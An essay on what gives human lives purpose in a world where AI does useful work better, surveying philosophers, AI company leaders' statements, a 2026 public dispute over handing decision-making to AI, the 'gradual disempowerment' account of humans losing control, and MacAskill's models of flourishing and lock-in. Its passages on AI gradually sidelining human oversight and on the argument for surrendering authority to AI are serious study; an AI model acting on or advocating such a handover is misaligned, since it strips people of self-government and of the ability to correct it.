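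In "The Absurd" (1971), Thomas Nagel imagines that we learn we were bred as food by creatures fond of human flesh. We would then have a cosmic purpose, but it wouldn't make our lives meaningful to us. The same reasoning applies if humanity was only ever a stage on the way to AI. Even if the AIs were grateful, a woman who spent her life teaching children to read would have no reason to think her life had been about producing machines.

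Nagel grants that serving God is supposed to be different, because believers share in God's glory. But he thinks that people who can step back from their own careers and ask what the point is can ask the same about God's glory. He considers life absurd because people take their lives seriously, yet can always step back to a view from which everything they care about seems arbitrary. A mouse's life isn't absurd in this way, because a mouse can't take that view. Believers may reply that anyone who saw God could no longer ask what the point is, and neither side can easily prove the other wrong.

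He isn't much troubled by this. If nothing we do now will matter in a million years, he argues, then by the same reasoning that fact doesn't matter now. He also argues that people don't need a cosmic purpose to justify what they do every day. Having a headache, for example, is reason enough to take an aspirin. He recommends living with irony instead of despair.

That last point shows why Nagel gives less comfort in a post-instrumental world than he seems to. He answers a doubt that comes from viewing life from too far away, and that doubt was just as strong before anyone built an AI. The doctor's doubt comes from within her work. She stayed late to study a scan because it made the patient more likely to live, which was as good a reason as a headache is for taking an aspirin. If a machine has already read the scan correctly, she no longer has that reason, and she can notice this without caring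 about the cosmos at all.

### Meaning without a cosmic purpose

Susan Wolf, a philosopher at the University of North Carolina, thinks that a life can be meaningful in a universe with no purpose. In her view, meaning arises when a person actively engages with things worth caring about, and has at least some success. Both the engagement and the worth are necessary. She discusses a version of the Greek myth of Sisyphus in which the gods, who have condemned him to roll a stone up a hill for ever, take pity on him and make him love it. He is then fulfilled, but she doesn't think that rolling the stone has become worthwhile. Sisyphus is very like the teacher with the pill in this respect.

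Thaddeus Metz also defends meaning without a cosmic purpose. He argues that people are much surer that some lives, such as Nelson Mandela's, have meaning than that God exists. This is a problem for anyone who claims that life can have meaning only if God exists.

But dropping the cosmic purpose doesn't remove the connection with usefulness. Bostrom admitted that the people of his utopia would fail Metz's test, because they would produce nothing of value. Wolf's examples of lives that lose some of their meaning include a man who builds up a company for his children, only for new technology to make its product obsolete, and a scientist whose life's work becomes useless when someone else announces the breakthrough a few weeks before him. She published these examples in 2007, but they fit Duminil-Copin's morning in October fairly closely. Her account also gives some reason for hope, since it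 treats friendship and music as worth caring about even when a person achieves nothing by them.

The most optimistic version of the denial comes from the writer David Chapman. *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (Chapman, 2026) asks what people would find meaningful if superintelligence brought about a eucatastrophe, a sudden turn of events that averts a disaster. Chapman doubts that much meaning would disappear, and thinks there might be far more of it than now. He says that cosmic or eternal meaning was never available, that people who look for it come to despise the meanings they do have, and that many would be better off if they stopped looking. He writes that "Meaning is only ever right here and right now", and that the here and now will survive superintelligence if people do.

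This leads him to criticise hope. Some people fear that once AI can satisfy every desire, there will be nothing to look forward to. Chapman replies that living for the future was always a way of avoiding the present, so losing it might be good for us. Keynes said something similar about the man who loves only his cat's kittens' kittens. This is partly right, but present activities often get their meaning from future ones. A teacher who spends Sunday evening preparing a lesson isn't avoiding the present. His work matters because of the children he will teach on Monday, and if they no longer need the lesson, it loses that meaning. Chapman and the Church disagree sharply about hope, because a Christian who gave up hoping for God would be giving up the purpose of human life.

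Chapman also argues that meanings are always fading and that new ones always replace them. An affair that once seemed the most important thing in the world may mean little ten years later. He is right about individual meanings, but many of the replacements are new ways of being needed, as when a retired nurse starts looking after her grandchildren. In a post-instrumental world, the meanings that depend on being needed would all disappear at once, and their replacements would have to come from something else.

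Chapman says work is meaningful only for a minority, and that most people enjoy their coworkers' company more than the job. He suggests they could still have company in an improved kind of village life. Jacobs's survey partly supports him, but the third of workers who cared most about the work itself are still a great many people. Villagers have also usually had good reasons to depend on one another.

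### The wish to matter

If the denial is correct, it answers half of what Douthat asked Kokotajlo. Humanity would have no purpose after a successful transition, but it has none now either, so it would be no worse off. Douthat also asked what Kokotajlo's children should think their adult lives were for, and the denial doesn't answer that. It may even make the question harder, because people who believe God has given them a purpose don't have to rely so heavily on their jobs or families for one.

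One reply is that nobody should need to be better than a machine. Hicks, in *Life's purpose after AI?*, notes that thousands of people already run faster than he does or are better at mathematics, and that this has never left him without a purpose. His purpose is to live his own life as well as he can. This is a good answer to someone like Lee Sedol, who wanted to be the best, but a weaker one to someone who wants to be needed. Einstein was better at physics than any schoolteacher, but schools still needed teachers because he couldn't teach every class, whereas a superintelligence could teach them all at once.

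However, a person can want to matter to somebody without being better than anyone, and the machine's ability is then irrelevant. If Sartre's student had lived in a solved world, France would not have needed him to fight, and a machine could have cooked his mother's meals and looked after her health. But his mother, who had already lost one son, would still have wanted him at home.

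## What AI company leaders say, and the dispute over who decides

Some people building AI also expect ties like the one between Sartre's student and his mother to matter more than usefulness. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that meaning comes mostly from human relationships and connection, not from economic labour. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects people to find plenty to do. In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies quarrelled in public about another thing people might lose, the power to decide together what happens to them.

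### The hunter and the farmer

In his essay, Amodei supposes that AI has greatly reduced disease and poverty and that democracy is thriving, and then asks how people will find meaning if AIs do everything. He calls this question more difficult than the earlier ones, meaning that the answer is fuzzier and harder to predict, not that he is more pessimistic. This slightly supports the claim that AI going well raises as hard a question as AI going wrong, but he was comparing the question with curing diseases and improving governments, not with preventing a catastrophe. He also found the economic half of the question, how people would get an income, harder than the half about meaning.

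Amodei thinks it is very likely a mistake to call a task meaningless just because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and they don't seem to mind. He plays video games and tries to get faster at biking up a mountain, and it doesn't bother him that other people are much better. He expects people to spend years on difficult projects, as they do now when they try to become Hollywood actors. This is plausible, but Amodei rides his bike in his time off from running a company that many people rely on, so we can't tell from his hobbies whether they would be enough to satisfy him on their own.

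Amodei and Altman also argue from history. Amodei suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without hunting and its rituals, and would have imagined our well-fed society as devoid of purpose. In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), Altman imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago looking at what many people do today and deciding that they have fake jobs and are playing games to entertain themselves. Altman hopes that we would find the jobs of the far future just as fake, and has no doubt that they will feel important to the people doing them. The blogger Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked him for the essay but criticized it as an attempt to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

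The argument is that if the hunter and the farmer would have been wrong about us, we are probably wrong about our descendants. The hunter would have been right that hunting would mostly disappear, but wrong to think that nothing could replace it. His descendants grew food, nursed the sick and taught children, and other people needed that work. So the comparison is a good reason to doubt anyone who thinks only his own kind of work can give life a purpose. It is much weaker evidence on whether people can do without being needed at all, because that has never happened. Lederman's comparison with the Italian valley had the same weakness.

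Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that people recovered from past shocks to jobs because each one affected only a small part of what humans can do. About 250 years ago, 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms, and when machines took over the farming, people moved to factories and later to offices. He would bet pretty strongly against the same thing happening with AI, which he calls a general substitute for human labour that will also be good at whatever new jobs people think of.

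He doesn't draw the same conclusion about meaning, because he thinks meaning never depended on economic value. He wants society to stop tying people's self-worth to their economic value. But people are also useful in ways nobody pays for. An AI good enough to take every new job would presumably also be good at planning a neighbour's garden or helping a nephew with his homework. His argument about jobs therefore also counts against the hunter-gatherer comparison, at least for people whose purpose comes from being useful.

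Altman sounded less sure in an interview in October 2025. ArnoldIT's *OpenAI Explains the Valueless Job* (2025) quotes him saying that thinking about the farmer made him "a little less worried" but "more worried in some other ways". He said that a farmer does real work by keeping people alive, and might see modern jobs as a way to fill the time.

The farmer would be wrong about most modern jobs. A payroll clerk seems to do nothing but type numbers, because the farmer can't see the few hundred families who would be short of money by the end of the month if she stopped. If machines did everything useful better than people, it would be right to call the remaining jobs games, and the people doing them would be like Suits's carpenter, who builds a house that nobody needs.

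In the same interview, according to Futurism's *Altman Reality*, Altman said he was willing to bet on "human drives being what they are". He will probably win that bet, but a person can have plenty to do and still wonder whether any of it matters. "The Gentle Singularity" argues more convincingly that people are built to care about what other people think and do, and not very much about machines. If that lasts, people will keep wanting things from one another that no machine can supply, as chess fans want to watch humans play.

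Amodei is more doubtful about the human touch. When his sister had medical problems during a pregnancy, she felt her care providers weren't giving her the answers or support she needed. She found that Claude, Anthropic's model, had a better bedside manner and was better at diagnosing the problem. The doctor in the imagined world might have hoped to keep at least the bedside manner. But Amodei was asking whether the human touch could provide jobs for nearly everyone. Even if it can't, most people could still have a few friends and relatives who want them in particular.

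Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, has suggested a much grander purpose. On 5 October he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and then has nothing left to do. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity. That would give humanity a cosmic purpose, but of the kind Nagel described, which does nothing to make anyone's own life meaningful. Musk has also said for years that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", and he backs technology that would connect human brains to computers so that people could keep up. A pet Labrador may have an excellent life, but it has no say in its family's decisions.

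### The dispute of November 2026

On 22 November, two days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, posted on X that people should not accept a "handover" of society to machines. Altman had made similar remarks earlier in the month, and neither man named Anthropic. Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference.

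On 25 November the news site Axios connected the remarks to Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, wrote that executives were pushing back against a common view inside the company that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told her that a number of employees had come to agree that people will end up giving such systems authority safely, and often should, instead of fighting to keep control. As Mills describes their reasoning, once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it authority becomes irrational or even unethical. People who hold this view often cite self-driving cars, arguing that if the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less.

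The headline was about "surrendering human free will", which means much more than giving up some decision-making power. People who let an AI agent choose how to fix software have already handed over a few decisions.

Mills also collected Amodei's own statements. In a February interview with The New York Times, he said that people would really want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and order humans around. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes an economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in humans and give out resources accordingly. The February remark is the strongest evidence, because the second is a forecast and the third comes from a list of possibilities, including a basic income, that Amodei says all have "tons of possible problems". Mills adds that Amodei has spoken of many cases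 where people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that Amodei has often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied on X the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He said it was absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but said that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

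He then distinguished governing from completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. He said that automating such tasks will save many lives, but that he may want limits where AI builds the next generation of AI, where too many people would lose their jobs at once, and where researchers can't yet trust an AI's work on alignment. With his last reason for limits, he came as close as anyone in the dispute to the question of purpose. People will sometimes prefer to do a thing themselves, he wrote, so that they can "stay deeply engaged in what matters to them", even if an AI would do it better.

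Amodei also accused other chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios covered Amodei's reply in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek, which published Castro's article, that the site stood by its reporting, that the report "speaks for itself" and that it had covered Anthropic's response at length.

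Axios and Amodei can both be right, since the report was mainly about what some employees think and the reply was about what Amodei thinks. Zvi wrote in *Being Against Handoverism* that, as far as he could tell, the reply matched everything else Amodei had said in public. The Straits Times objected that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. The objection is mostly fair, because although he defended a comment about autonomous weapons, he did not mention the one about turning over life-critical cases. Everyone involved also had a commercial interest. Anthropic had listed its shares only a week before, and Altman and Wang work for its competitors.

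### From tasks to government

Amodei's distinction is clear enough in a car, where the machine drives and the passenger decides where to go, but less clear when an AI system in a hospital chooses which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed. By Amodei's February remark, this is the sort of task people should want to turn over. But the choice also depends on a view about whose life comes first, which in a democracy is for the public to debate.

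The size of the task given to AI therefore matters less than who sets its aims and whether people can take back control. A city that lets software run its traffic lights still governs itself, as long as the council can tell the software to favour buses over cars, or switch it off. If nobody on the council understands the traffic any more and every change they make causes a jam, they will soon stop making changes, even though they still have the legal power to do so.

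Dean Ball, who heads a team at OpenAI that studies the long-term future, thinks much of the industry expects AI to sideline humans everywhere, a view he calls the "silent consensus". Speaking at Harvard in October, he said that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives Ball's own views rather than the company's, describes a hypothetical firm that can do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture goods almost without human labour. If the people in charge only slow the firm down, its owners have a strong reason to hand control to AI, and so do the owners of every competing firm.

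Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the most detailed account of this process in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They argue that states and firms have served people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. States and firms have also been unable to run without people's work, taxes and cooperation. AI weakens the second reason, and the first may then weaken too:

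1. Firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and a firm that refuses loses business to one that doesn't.
2. As wages shrink, the state comes to depend on taxes from AI profits. It has less to gain from keeping its citizens educated, healthy and content.
3. Firms use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to slow the replacement down.

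No machine has to rebel for any of this to happen. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked.

Ball and Amodei, who work for rival companies, both accept much of this account. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Ball makes much the same point about rulers as Kokotajlo, and adds that autonomous weapons and data centres may soon replace the soldiers and taxpayers whose cooperation rulers have needed. He warns that people could be losing their power even while they still vote. Amodei writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population, and he worries that the bargain may fail once that need ends.

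Some evidence points the other way. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who no longer work but do vote. Norway has been rich in oil for half a century and is still a democracy, though the oil-rich Gulf states are not democracies. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs its workers, and that pensioners' votes count partly because governments would struggle to rule if workers stopped obeying. Ball himself adds that someone who held the silent consensus five or ten years ago would have expected far more unemployment by now than there is.

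Zvi doubts that any AI company has a plan that avoids handing control to AI. The only alternative he sees that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligence. The alignment researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak have both rejected handing over control. Barak hopes people can stay in charge by using AI to monitor other AI, but according to Zvi, he also thinks this won't succeed on the current path.

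### Whether governing ourselves is part of what we are for

Suppose all this happens and the machines govern well. The doctor plays the cello, the mother reads to her daughter, and no human being has made an important public decision for fifty years. The essay *human empowerment in an ai society* distinguishes individuals losing agency from humanity losing the ability to steer, and these people have suffered only the second. They may even have more freedom in their daily lives than anyone today. Their world could be a pleasant version of the one the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears, where there are still "clouds and trees and cats" but nobody understands finance, politics or science any longer.

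Amodei told Axios that people should keep self-determination even if autocrats would decide better, so he must see it as more than a safeguard against bad rulers. If it were only a safeguard, people would lose nothing by giving it up to rulers who were certain to govern well. But he doesn't say what makes it so valuable.

Ball told his audience at Harvard that people built civilisation, so its future should remain a human conversation, which AI may join but not take over. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agrees with his conclusion but criticises him for giving no role to virtue or value. The criticism is fair, because having built civilisation might give people the right to decide its future, but it doesn't explain why deciding it would be good for them. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland offered a religious reason, telling Axios that God gave dominion over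 the earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". That would make governing part of a cosmic purpose, though only for people who share his faith. In the Vatican's account, by contrast, people could reach their ultimate goal under any ruler.

John Stuart Mill gave a secular argument for self-government in 1861. He rejected the common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if the monarch were sure to be good, because it would mean one man "of superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". People who can't affect public matters have little reason to think about them, and he expected both their minds and their sympathies to shrink. He thought that serving on a jury or in a local office taught people to weigh interests other than their own. This argument applies as much to a perfect ruler as to a bad one. But it depends on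 self-government's effect on character, which people might be able to get in another way, perhaps by running a large choir.

Both sides can quote Aristotle. He called humans political animals and defined a citizen as someone who shares in judging and holding office. But he also thought that if one man so surpassed everyone else in virtue and political ability that he was like a god among them, it would be natural for the rest to obey him gladly.

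A person probably doesn't need a share in government to have a meaningful life. Most people in history lived under rulers they didn't choose, and a single vote almost never decides an election today. European aristocrats lost most of their power as their countries industrialised, but many still lived very comfortably, and few people consider their loss of power a tragedy. However, they lost it largely to other people, and they kept the same vote as everyone else. If machines governed, people would have a vote only if the machines gave them one.

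Self-government, like prayer but unlike curing patients or proving theorems, is something a machine can't do for people by being better at it. If a machine worked out which laws the citizens would have passed and enacted them, the laws would be identical, but the citizens would not have governed themselves. People in a solved world would still have to decide whether parents may redesign their children, which places to leave wild, and how far people should change their own nature. Greater intelligence may not settle such questions for people who want different things. Self-government could therefore be a real purpose in a post-instrumental world, and one that people share. It would probably fill only part of most lives, although ancient Athens kept a pool of 6,000 citizens ready to serve as jurors each year.

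It would also have a drawback, because voters who overruled a machine on medical questions could do as much harm as a doctor who overruled it. Amodei's distinction is most useful here, because people can keep choosing the aims and leave most of the work to machines. For example, the citizens could decide how much risk to accept in a new drug and let the machine design it.

People would still need the power to enforce their decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. They might not notice the loss. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux asks how people would know that they had begun to lose their agency. One test would be to reverse a decision that the machines had made and see whether anything changed.

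## Comparing the stakes with catastrophe, and whether the question can wait

People who gradually lost control of their own affairs might be so comfortable that they never noticed. Such a loss is hard to weigh against a catastrophe that kills everyone. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) suggests a simple model for comparing the two. The essay opens a series from Forethought, the research organisation where he works, on how to improve the future if humanity survives. Purpose is only a small part of his subject, but his model can be used to test one version of the parity claim, that as much is at stake in purpose as in preventing a catastrophe.

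### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill uses two quantities, *Surviving* and *Flourishing*, written here as p and v. Surviving is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that makes the future almost worthless. Flourishing is how good the future would be on average if humanity survives, on a scale from 0 (worthless) to 1 (the best humanity could achieve). The expected value of the future is therefore p × v.

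Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) counts an outcome as a catastrophe only if it destroys nearly everything, leaving the future's value within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. A permanent loss of 90 per cent of humanity's potential would be an existential catastrophe on the usual definition, but in this model it counts as survival with a low v.

Suppose people could remove the risk of catastrophe completely. The expected value would rise from pv to v, a gain of (1 − p)v. If they could instead make the future perfect but leave the risk as it was, the value would rise from pv to p, a gain of p(1 − v). The second gain is larger when:

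p(1 − v) > (1 − p)v

p − pv > v − pv

p > v

So perfecting the future is worth more exactly when p is greater than v. People have more to gain by raising whichever of the two is further from its maximum.

MacAskill illustrates this with p = 0.8 and v = 0.1, which he says are close to his own views. Removing the risk then gains 0.02, and perfecting the future gains 0.72, or 36 times as much. But if survivors could expect a future 90 per cent as good as the best possible one, removing the risk would gain 0.18, more than twice the 0.08 gained by perfecting the future. The table adds the two ends of the range that Forethought considers reasonable.

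| p | v | Gain from removing the risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

Most of the disagreement is therefore about v.

### Why the future might fall far short

In Forethought's *Better Futures*, the full series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a very good future is a small target. They point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some terrible moral flaw, such as slavery, and that even the victims often didn't recognise it as wrong. They then describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at any time, with no war and almost no suffering. They think even this world could miss most of what was possible, in ways its inhabitants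 might never notice:

- *Scale.* The future could be far smaller than it might have been, or have the wrong balance between the number of lives and how good each one is.
- *Digital beings.* People might treat conscious machines as property, or give them so many votes that human values disappear.
- *Wellbeing.* People might fill the world with bliss when other things matter too, or with striving and achievement when only bliss matters.
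- *Space.* A few early claimants could take nearly all the resources beyond Earth, or a fairer system could give them to people who waste them.
- *Suffering, equality and variety.* The future could allow too much suffering, become extremely unequal, or consist of almost identical lives.
- *Banned goods.* Governments might forbid the most valuable experiences, much as they forbid most recreational drugs now.
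- *Haste.* The first generation with enough power could make its own values permanent before thinking them through.

They add stranger possibilities, such as mistakes about whether we live in a simulation.

One flaw could do so much damage because the things that make a future good may multiply instead of adding up. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of 0.02. Similarly, a woman with good friends, plenty of money and severe chronic pain may have a much worse life than her average score would suggest.

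A society's size matters even more if value grows in proportion to the resources people use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would then achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

The low estimate of v has a consequence that few people would accept. In this model, if common-sense utopia is worth 0.1, it is worse than a gamble with an 11 per cent chance of the best future and an 89 per cent chance of extinction, even though its inhabitants would be very fortunate. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) concedes that taking a more extreme gamble of this kind, with a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction, goes against intuition.

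The natural explanation is that goodness has an upper limit and common-sense utopia is already fairly close to it, so v is high. Forethought replies that badness doesn't seem to have a limit, since a hell with ten times as many people seems many times worse. If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, then even a tiny chance of an enormous hell would make human survival bad on average. This is a serious problem for the idea that goodness has a limit, though not obviously a worse one than having to prefer the gamble.

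Survivors might also aim for the best future. Almost no arrangement of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because people design them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill says that arguments like this raised his estimate of v from under 1 per cent to about 10 per cent, and that he then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after further thought. He and Moorhouse doubt that people would follow a superintelligent adviser who told them to give up something they wanted. They are more hopeful about trade, in which people who want a common-sense utopia could, for example, have the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to people who want as much happiness as possible.

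A future with a low v could still be wonderful for everybody in it, even if it were worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best one. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse concedes that the model can give the false impression that life in such a future would feel empty.

### How much of the shortfall concerns purpose

Human purpose falls mostly under wellbeing in this list, and the mistake could be to value it either too much or too little. If hedonism is right, a world where people strive and achieve wastes resources that could have produced more pleasure.

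To match the risk of catastrophe in MacAskill's first example, the lack of purpose would have to account for 0.02 ÷ 0.72, or about 2.8 per cent, of the shortfall. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much of the shortfall concerns purpose, and the shortfall doesn't divide neatly into shares if the factors multiply.

The figure of 2.8 per cent also makes the test sound easier than it is. Solving the problem of purpose would have to raise v from 0.1 to 0.125, making the future a quarter better than it would otherwise have been. The required improvement is a quarter whatever the value of v, because removing a 20 per cent risk multiplies the expected value of the future by 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. If v is already 0.9, an improvement that large is impossible, because the result would be better than the best possible future.

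Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in five should therefore ask whether the world would be a quarter better overall if people kept the purposes they stand to lose. Someone who puts the risk at one in twenty needs an improvement of only about 5 per cent. So the lower a person's estimate of the risk, the easier it is to accept that purpose matters as much as catastrophe.

Forethought has another argument that would lower the bar. A world that narrowly escapes disaster is probably badly run in other ways, so saving it may be worth less than it seems. In its example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a v of 0.19, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and a v of 0.01. The average risk is still 20 per cent and the average v is still 0.1. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world was badly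 run, and its expected v is only 0.019. With these numbers, solving the problem of purpose would match removing the risk if it made the future only about 4 per cent better.

Whether purpose matters that much depends on what makes a life good. A hedonist will say it doesn't, provided people still enjoy themselves. Bostrom and Lederman both think other goods could make up for the loss of purpose. Somebody who agrees with Metz that a meaningful life must produce something of value could reasonably think the loss would take away a quarter of the future's value. But the loss would have to be permanent, because two generations of grief would hardly affect the value of a future that lasted millions of years.

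MacAskill's reasons for thinking v is low also make *human* purpose look less important. He expects digital beings to vastly outnumber people. If value depends on the total across all of them, whether a few billion humans feel needed matters very little, unless digital beings need a purpose too. A more ordinary view of value gives human purpose more weight, but it also makes common-sense utopia look close to the best possible future, which raises the value of removing the risk. Someone could avoid both conclusions by judging the future on a human scale and holding that a comfortable world without purpose would be only half as good as it could be. Then v would be 0.5, and with p = 0.8, removing the risk would gain 0.1 and raising v to 1 would gain 0.4. But this requires valuing purpose much more highly than Bostrom or Lederman does.

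The model also leaves out some reasons for preventing a catastrophe. MacAskill says that people have special obligations to those alive now, and that these generally favour survival. The mother in the imagined household has a very strong reason to keep her daughter alive even if she knows nothing about other galaxies.

So the stakes could be comparable, but only if the loss of purpose was both large and lasting.

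### The case for waiting

Even a question with enormous stakes can wait if people will be able to answer it later. Bostrom once proposed a rule called *maxipok*, which says that people who want to do the most good for the world should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If people survive, they can spend centuries working out how to live, a chance that extinction would remove.

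Future generations would probably be better at answering this question than we are. Stein's review, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, summarises the argument in MacAskill's earlier book that future generations will likely have more insight than we do, and that we should not impose our values on them. They would also have better AI to help them. Forethought accepts that early work on problems that arise late may prove irrelevant, which can greatly reduce its value. A new field of research also takes years to produce much, and superintelligence might arrive first.

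Waiting is especially useful for questions about purpose, because people could draw on experience. If the doctor took up the cello and played for ten years in a world that no longer needed her, she would know more than any philosopher does now about whether the cello was enough to give her life purpose.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) questions whether human extinction would permanently end civilisation in this part of the universe. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If he is right, preventing extinction is less valuable for the universe as a whole, but extinction would still be irreversible for us, and his argument doesn't help answer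 what people are for.

### Lock-in and early choices

The case for waiting assumes that survivors will still be free to act on what they learn. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that they may not be. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, could keep a set of values or an institution in place for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper defines *lock-in* as an event that rules out most of the possible long-run outcomes for some feature of the world, when people had been very unsure which would occur.

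In the past, rulers died, their children disagreed with them, and officials gradually reinterpreted their laws. MacAskill describes how a dominant government could avoid this. It could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, put it in command of automated soldiers and police, and store copies in many places. The government could periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

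A government wouldn't need to be able to do this from the start. It might at first secure its power for only ten years, then use those years to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be, and that events other than extinction or an AI takeover will settle most of that third.

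Some of these early choices directly affect human purpose. Parents may one day be able to choose what their children will want. They could have children who are content to be useless, or children who long to be needed but aren't. The contented children might never see a reason to reconsider the choice, so it would stand even if it was a mistake. Adults could do the same to themselves by removing a wish along with any desire to have it back.

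Early decisions about power and property could also last. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company that seized the resources of the solar system could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. If people gave up self-government in the same period, later generations who decided it was part of their purpose might be unable to get it back.

Efforts to prevent a catastrophe could even cause lock-in. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical 1 per cent risk that terrorists will use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would eliminate this risk, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less varied, which would make all later civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the world government, even though the loss is about five times the gain.

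Lock-in may be less permanent than this suggests. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that a single power on Earth would still have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but a billion years is still long enough to be a concern. A reader made a better objection in a comment on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*. An AI with fixed values would keep learning about the world, and what it learned could change the meaning of the concepts used to express those values. For example, an AI told to keep people "useful" might interpret that word quite differently after a thousand years.

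Another reader argued that most kinds of lock-in bad enough to matter would destroy over 90 per cent of the future's value, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. If so, Bostrom's rule of preventing existential catastrophes would also cover a permanent and nearly total loss of what makes life worthwhile. Preventing that loss would then be more urgent, but it would no longer be a separate problem from preventing catastrophe.

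Lock-in is a reason to take the question of purpose seriously without rushing to answer it. Robert Wiblin, summarizing his February 2026 interview with MacAskill, warns that making today's best guesses permanent could build in errors nobody can see yet. For example, an AI that enforced the Vatican's rule about medical decisions for a million years would protect the doctor's purpose but might also cause a great many deaths.

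MacAskill proposes aiming first for a good intermediate state, which he calls *viatopia*. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) compares humanity to a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. A society in viatopia would be safe from catastrophe, avoid irreversible decisions, and give people the time and freedom to reflect. People can therefore put off deciding what their purpose is, but they can't safely delay deciding which changes to human nature and government to keep reversible, because others may make those changes in the meantime.

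### Cowen's surfeit of meaning

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in London on 8 July, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) offers a different reason not to worry yet. He expects "a surfeit of meaning for quite a long time", because people will have to rebuild all their institutions around AI, including companies, charities, universities and film studios. He calls this the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken, and he is not sure people will do it well. He points to Buffalo, New York, where he says the buildings from before 1940 are gorgeous and the ones from after the Second World War are horrible.

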